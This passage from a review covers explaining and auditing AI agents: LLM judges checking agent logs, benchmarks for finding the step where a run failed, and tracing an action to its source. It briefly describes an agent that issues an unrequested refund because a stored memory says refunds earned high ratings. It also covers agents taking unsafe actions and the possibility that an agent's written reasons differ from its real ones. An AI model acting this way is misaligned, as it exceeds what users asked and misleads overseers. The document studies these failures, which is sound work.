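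Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey with the same main title as Saulières's, called for benchmarks that include people. Only 12 of the 49 papers they reviewed (24%) had a user study. The count was 16 of 74 (22%) in a later survey by Milani and colleagues, which Towers and colleagues cite, and 55 of 238 (23%) in Saulières's survey. The surveys selected papers differently, so these figures can't establish a trend. Nauta and colleagues' figure for new explanation methods in general was 22%.

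### Checking the logs of language-model agents

Language-model agents usually leave a readable log of their messages, tool calls and results. Chaduvula and colleagues tested whether checking these logs reveals more about failures than attributions do. One agent handled 50 airline customer-service tasks, and another handled 33 web-search tasks. A separate language model, GPT-5, read each log and flagged violations of six rules, including choosing a suitable tool, recovering from errors and keeping track of the situation.

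In the airline tasks, the clearest sign of failure was the agent losing track of the situation. GPT-5 flagged this in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this flag and 73.5% of those without it. These percentages correspond to 19 failed runs and 31 successful ones, but the paper's overall results list 22 and 28, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful runs, perhaps because it included small mistakes from which the agent recovered.

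In the web tasks, GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool in 48.4% of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. Even if the flag were unrelated to success, there would be a nearly 30% chance that neither successful run was flagged.

To compare this with attributions, the researchers reduced each airline run to its six flags, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and calculated SHAP values. The values ranked misunderstanding the user's intent first and losing track of the situation second. This ranking shows which problems were associated with failure across all 50 runs, but it cannot show where a particular run went wrong. The comparison put attributions at a disadvantage because the six flags don't record when anything happened. An attribution method that receives the agent's actual steps has a better chance of locating the error.

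The log checks also depend on GPT-5's judgment, and the study did not compare its flags with human labels. GPT-5 was not told which runs had succeeded, but it could easily infer failure from an error message at the end of a log, and this may lead it to flag more faults. A hospital that wants to use such a judge could have two staff members independently label a sample of logs and measure how often the judge agrees with them. It could also take logs of successful runs, change room 214 to 241 at one step, and count how often the judge flags the change.

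Even a reliable judge can only check what the log contains. An agent's written reasons may not be the ones it acted on, and a missing tool result can make a sensible action look like a mistake.

### Finding the step where a run failed

A flag that an agent lost track of the situation is more useful if it comes with the step where this happened. In failure attribution, a method reads the log of a failed run and names the mistake step, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Researchers mostly score this by

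step accuracy = (runs where the method names the labelled step) / (all failed runs)

When several agents work together, agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the method identifies the right agent, even if it identifies the wrong step.

Who&When, a widely used benchmark, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, some assembled by software and others designed by people. According to *FALAT* (2026), the best language model alone found the labelled step in 38.8% of the runs by software-assembled teams and 18.9% of the runs by human-designed teams. *FALAT*'s own method, which follows the dependencies between steps, raised these figures to 46.0% and 29.1%. For the human-designed teams, it identified the right agent in 73.0% of runs, so an investigator would usually know which agent to examine but not which step.

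Newer models have not solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna examine runs from two benchmarks, Who&When and TraceElephant, step by step. The models found the labelled step in 16 to 32% of runs.

Some papers also give credit for a near miss. *DeFA* (2026) reports how often a method comes within one or three steps of the labeled step. This is reasonable if a person will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it makes guessing much more successful. In a 20-step run, a random guess has a 5% chance of naming the exact step. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, always answering "step 10" comes within three steps of the mistake 35% of the time.

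The labels may be open to dispute. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes them as costly and often ambiguous, because identifying the decisive step can require expert knowledge. *DeFA* notes that some runs in a newer version of Who&When have several acceptable answers. A low score can therefore mean that the method was wrong or that it chose another defensible step. Before concluding that the method was wrong, a tester should check how often two experts choose the same step.

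### Tracing an action to its source

An agent can also do something undesirable without failing. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues a refund when the customer only asked where a parcel was. The customer is happy and the log contains no error, so failure attribution does not apply. The cause was a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

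To find such causes, their method reveals the log to the model one item at a time and measures how much each item raises the probability of the action:

gain from item i = log p(action | items 1 to i) − log p(action | items 1 to i − 1)

It then looks for the most influential sentence in the highest-scoring items. In one run, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user described earning $800 with the help of an expensive laptop.

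The top-ranked sentence matched human labels in 93.75% of cases, but the researchers had constructed only eight runs, and this score covered only sentences within items the method had already selected. The labels came from five people who marked the sentences they thought most likely to have influenced the agent, so the score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Deleting the laptop story and running the agent again several times would test faithfulness more directly.

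Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, built a much larger benchmark of 1,351 runs, each with a label for the main source of the agent's action. They tried the same kind of incremental score and a leave-one-out score, which removes one item from the complete log and measures how far the probability of the action falls. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled source first:

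| What the agent did | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Took an unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refused an unsafe request | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All runs | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Neither method is better for every kind of action, so a tester who checked only ordinary tasks would choose the one that does worse on refusals. Accuracy also depends on how far the source is from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out was right 85.2% of the time when the source came immediately before the action, but 36.8% when it came earlier. For ordinary tasks with an earlier source, it was right only 12.0% of the time. A likely reason is that the agent had repeated the user's request in its own notes, so removing the original changed little. ROAR has the same problem with redundant inputs in loan records.

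Language models helped write these labels, and Chen, Sun and colleagues accept that some runs may have other plausible explanations. Both methods also need the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. If the company behind an agent doesn't provide them, an investigator who substitutes another model will learn what would have influenced that model rather than the agent.

### A test plan for the step, the run and the policy

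A hospital that buys explanations for its robot and its scheduling agent could test claims about a step, a whole run and a policy separately:

| | Step | Whole run | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The robot took the corridor because of the collision risk in the hall | The medicine went to the wrong room because the scheduling agent copied 214 as 241 | Staff who see the explanations know what the robot is trying to achieve |
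| Evidence needed | A saved state in which the tester can change the risk and rerun the choice | A complete log, independent human labels and repeated restarts | Robots trained for different goals, and staff who have to identify each goal |
| Comparison | Changing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls | Restarts with the original number | Staff who watch ordinary recordings |
| Result against the claim | The robot still takes the corridor when the hall is empty | Correcting the number doesn't increase successful deliveries | Both groups identify the goals equally often |

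The explanation of the step implies an exact prediction. With the rewards described earlier, the short route has an expected return of −3 − 50p at a collision risk of p, and the long route has −6. The robot should therefore switch to the hall when its estimate of the collision risk there falls below 6%. If it switches only at 2%, or not at all, the explanation is incomplete.

The tester could restart the scheduling agent 20 times from the step where it copied the number, and another 20 times with the number corrected. Suppose the medicine reaches the right room twice with the original number and 18 times with the corrected one. This would be strong evidence that the wrong number caused the failure, but it would not prove that the error began at this step, because correcting the number just before the delivery would also have worked. To find where the error began, the tester has to look through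 the log for the first place where 241 appears.

The tester should choose the runs before seeing the explanations, include successful runs, and report both the accuracy per step and the number of runs with a fully correct explanation.

When testing an explanation of the policy, the hospital should include situations that the staff consider risky, as well as moments that are important by the robot's own estimates. It should repeat the test after every retraining, because the new policy may pursue the old goal in a different way, or may have a new goal even though the robot behaves the same on an ordinary day.
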